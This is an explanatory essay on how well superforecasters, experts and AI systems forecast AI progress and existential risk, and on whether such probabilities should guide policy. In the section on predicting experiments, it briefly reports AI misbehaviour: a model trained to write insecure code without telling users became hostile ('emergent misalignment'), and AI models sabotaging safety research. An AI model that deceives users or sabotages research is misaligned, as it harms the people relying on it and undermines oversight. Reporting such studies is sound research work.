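### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

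In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and experts to estimate risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month, four-stage process designed to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions.

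| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

The experts put the probability of extinction six times as high as the superforecasters did, but the probability of a catastrophe only about twice as high. Karger warned in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities, so all of these numbers may be too high or too low. The figures for AI come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), which also reports that a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although they could earn money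 by persuading others.

Three years later, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored only about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

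Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which both rules predict well. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Neither rule helps forecast a takeover, because the first always predicts that none will happen and the second has no past takeovers to extend.

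Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
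| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four depend on how fast AI models improved. If they amount to a single result, the evidence is closer to the typical ratio for one question, about 3 to 1.

The experts also expected more progress in climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate in that field. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expect all technology to advance quickly.

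Being right about the speed of AI progress also doesn't show that someone is right about the danger. The superforecasters who estimated Carlsmith's premises were more confident than he was that people could build powerful AI, yet saw far less risk.

The correlations between short-term accuracy and views on the various long-term risks were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped the short-term scores would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but a funder can't use them to choose between estimates of 0.38% and 3%. The test isn't very sensitive, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill. If half of the variation in people's scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave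 this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts that AI progress has overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and others. In late 2025 it asked them how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% when the institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

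A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the apparent gain of five years' expected progress in a few months rests on a small sample. At the time of the survey, the four best models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but with so few problems, the standard error of its score is about 12 percentage points.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May,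 before the survey closed. That result exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months of the year left.

These examples may make forecasters look more biased than they are. A forecast for December can be proven too low as early as May, but it can't be proven too high until December. A list of failed forecasts compiled halfway through the year will therefore contain mostly underestimates. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed give a fairer picture, though those in the 2022 tournament were also too low on AI.

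Panel members seem to be learning. Over nine months, experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group in 2022, now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts do.

People who already worried about AI did better on some questions. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored the forecasts that 421 survey respondents had made about developments in 2025. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The table compares some of their median forecasts with the results.

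| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
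| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's forecasters predicted most benchmarks well, but revenue and public opinion badly. Three questions closer to safety asked whether OpenAI would raise the level of danger it assigned to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels, so the medians' Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but they show that good benchmark forecasts don't guarantee good forecasts of danger ratings.

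Again, respondents who expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done quite well. Company leaders know about unreleased systems and can influence release dates, but neither advantage would help them much in forecasting the chance of an AI takeover.

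### Forecasts over decades

All of these forecasts covered a few years at most, while the funder's coin-toss question runs to 2045. Forecasts are usually less accurate further into the future. A 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 300 days is less than a twentieth of the time to 2045.

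In 2023, Philip Tetlock, who made superforecasting famous, and colleagues published a study of political forecasts that reached up to 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where specialists had shown no advantage at short range.

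This gives some reason to think that expertise can improve long-range forecasts, and that greater accuracy on near-term questions is a useful sign of such expertise. The AI experts' better short-term record on AI therefore counts slightly in their favour. But nuclear proliferation and border changes happen slowly, and forecasters in 1988 had a long history of both to study.

Track records for long-range forecasts are rare. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead and found little he could use. Forecasters had often described the event too vaguely for anyone to tell whether it happened, and they rarely gave probabilities. Even when a forecast was clear, it was hard to know how difficult the question had been. For example, correctly predicting in 1990 that France would still exist in 2010 would show little forecasting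 skill.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Alignment researchers might still be good at predicting the results of research like their own. That would matter to a funder, because a grant reduces the risk only if the research produces something.

A well-known result from 2025 suggests that alignment researchers can be badly surprised by experiments. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment". Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and respondents found the real one highly surprising. This doesn't show how often alignment experiments surprise people, because researchers are most likely to run such a survey when they already have a strange result.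 But *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers also did poorly at predicting the results of six AI safety experiments.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test that covers AI research more generally. Experts judged which of two methods from recent papers had performed better. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, drawn from five topics that included alignment. The majority was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as chance. Accuracy was only 60% even when Wen and colleagues used the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight.

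A language model trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs was right for 29 of the 45, or 64.4%. Its lead of seven pairs over the experts could still be luck, since the standard error of each score is about seven percentage points. The 45 pairs were also unusually hard, and the same system reached 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a grant-maker would spend on a proposal. The study had between six and 12 pairs on each topic, too few to show whether alignment is harder to predict than the other topics.

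Newer models can predict the results of experiments to some extent without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI systems propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and then measured the effect of each. The best of five models, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions explained 49% of the variance in the results. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea with the highest predicted gain from a large set would achieve on average 70% (√0.49) of the gain from choosing the best idea.

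Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects. When a change actually moved the score by two standard deviations, the best model had typically predicted about 1.2. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with incomplete information should underestimate the most extreme results, so a test of calibration has to start from the forecast. In the same data, when the best model predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8 (0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61). By that measure it slightly overestimated effects, and the other four did so by more.

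Accuracy also varied widely by task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variance on one task and 2% on another. All eight tasks were standard competition problems with a clear score, which alignment research often lacks. A funder could reasonably use such a model to help rank similar experiments, but not to judge whether an untested line of research will work.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

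AI systems now also compete with people at forecasting world events. One regular test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, half of each forecaster's score comes from questions on prediction sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and half comes from questions built from datasets.

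In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. On an early ranking that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that they are now close, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters. He takes "parity" to mean that the two groups' scores are statistically indistinguishable.

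AI entries took first, second and fifth place in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, as the Hindustan Times reported. In a separate contest on the same site, ten professional forecasters faced a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the 2026 contest.

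These live contests are better evidence than papers that test AI on past events, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that information about the answers can leak into tests on past events, which makes the models look better than they are.

But the forecasters earned these scores on questions that resolve soon. Metaculus Cup questions resolved within a season. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench questions have resolved, and most of those had the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has an interest in the comparison, but a question about Mars in 2030 can't have counted toward anyone's score as a resolved forecast.

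AI forecasters have also struggled with conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them, about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. To compare allocations, a funder needs interventional estimates, which are even harder to make than conditional ones.

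### The argument against using these probabilities in policy

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore numerical estimates of existential risk from AI. They argue that a legitimate government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a made-up number isn't a justification. They see three ways to justify a probability, and argue that none works for existential risk from AI.

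Forecasters usually estimate the chance of an event by counting similar events. Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change their answer by about 20%. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no event has a perfect comparison group, so the problem is one of degree. Some steps also have closer comparisons than the whole question does. For example, companies have often released products with known defects, and that record is relevant to whether they would release a flawed AI system.

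A good theory can replace past cases. No asteroid impact has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory exists for technology and government. Economists such as Jones and groups such as EleutherAI have built models of AI risk, but they had to guess the most important inputs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster's judgement about AI risk, because skill at predicting elections needn't carry over to AI and ordinary records can't reveal whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts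 to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better score. With a score based on the logarithm of the stated probability, it would take about 100 million.

Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance variation between the two sets of questions hides the difference between the forecasters. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Someone who gave 1% to each of 300 independent events, none of which happened, would already look badly calibrated, because there would be only a 5% chance of that if the forecasts were right. So it is possible in principle to detect that someone exaggerates small risks. But hardly anyone has a record like this, and a person who can estimate the chance of a rare earthquake may still be wrong about AI,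 so the premise mostly holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because domain experts generally forecast less well. The tournament's later scores don't support that, and *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* finds it unclear whether general forecasters outperform experts.

The main reply is that decisions depend on probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that Congress already holds hearings on the assumption that the risk from AI is large enough to matter, without saying how large. A published estimate gives people something definite to disagree with. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that probabilities let people hold forecasters accountable for their predictions of AI progress.

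The estimate often doesn't need to be precise. A doctoral researcher commenting on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus suggested starting with the decision and working out how high the risk would have to be to change it. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion, and a rule would remove a tenth of the risk. If the rule costs $20 billion, it is worth adopting when the risk is above 0.2%. The tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI, 0.38% and 3%, are both above that, so the two groups should agree. If the rule costs $100 billion, the threshold is 1% and falls between them. (The costs and benefits are invented.)

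Rankings of programmes can be even less sensitive to errors in the risk estimate. If one programme would remove 10% of the risk and another 5% for the same money, the first is better whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. But the 10% and 5% are also judgements, and nobody has a record of making such judgements well.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, expecting these to increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

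They also limit their argument to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out a foundation using forecasts to choose between grants.

Another reader noted that AI has no baseline level of risk without safety work, which is a problem for foundations too. People can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, and then ask how much a deflection programme would help. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building a product that works, so an estimate of the risk "without safety work" describes a world in which companies don't try to make their products do what customers want.
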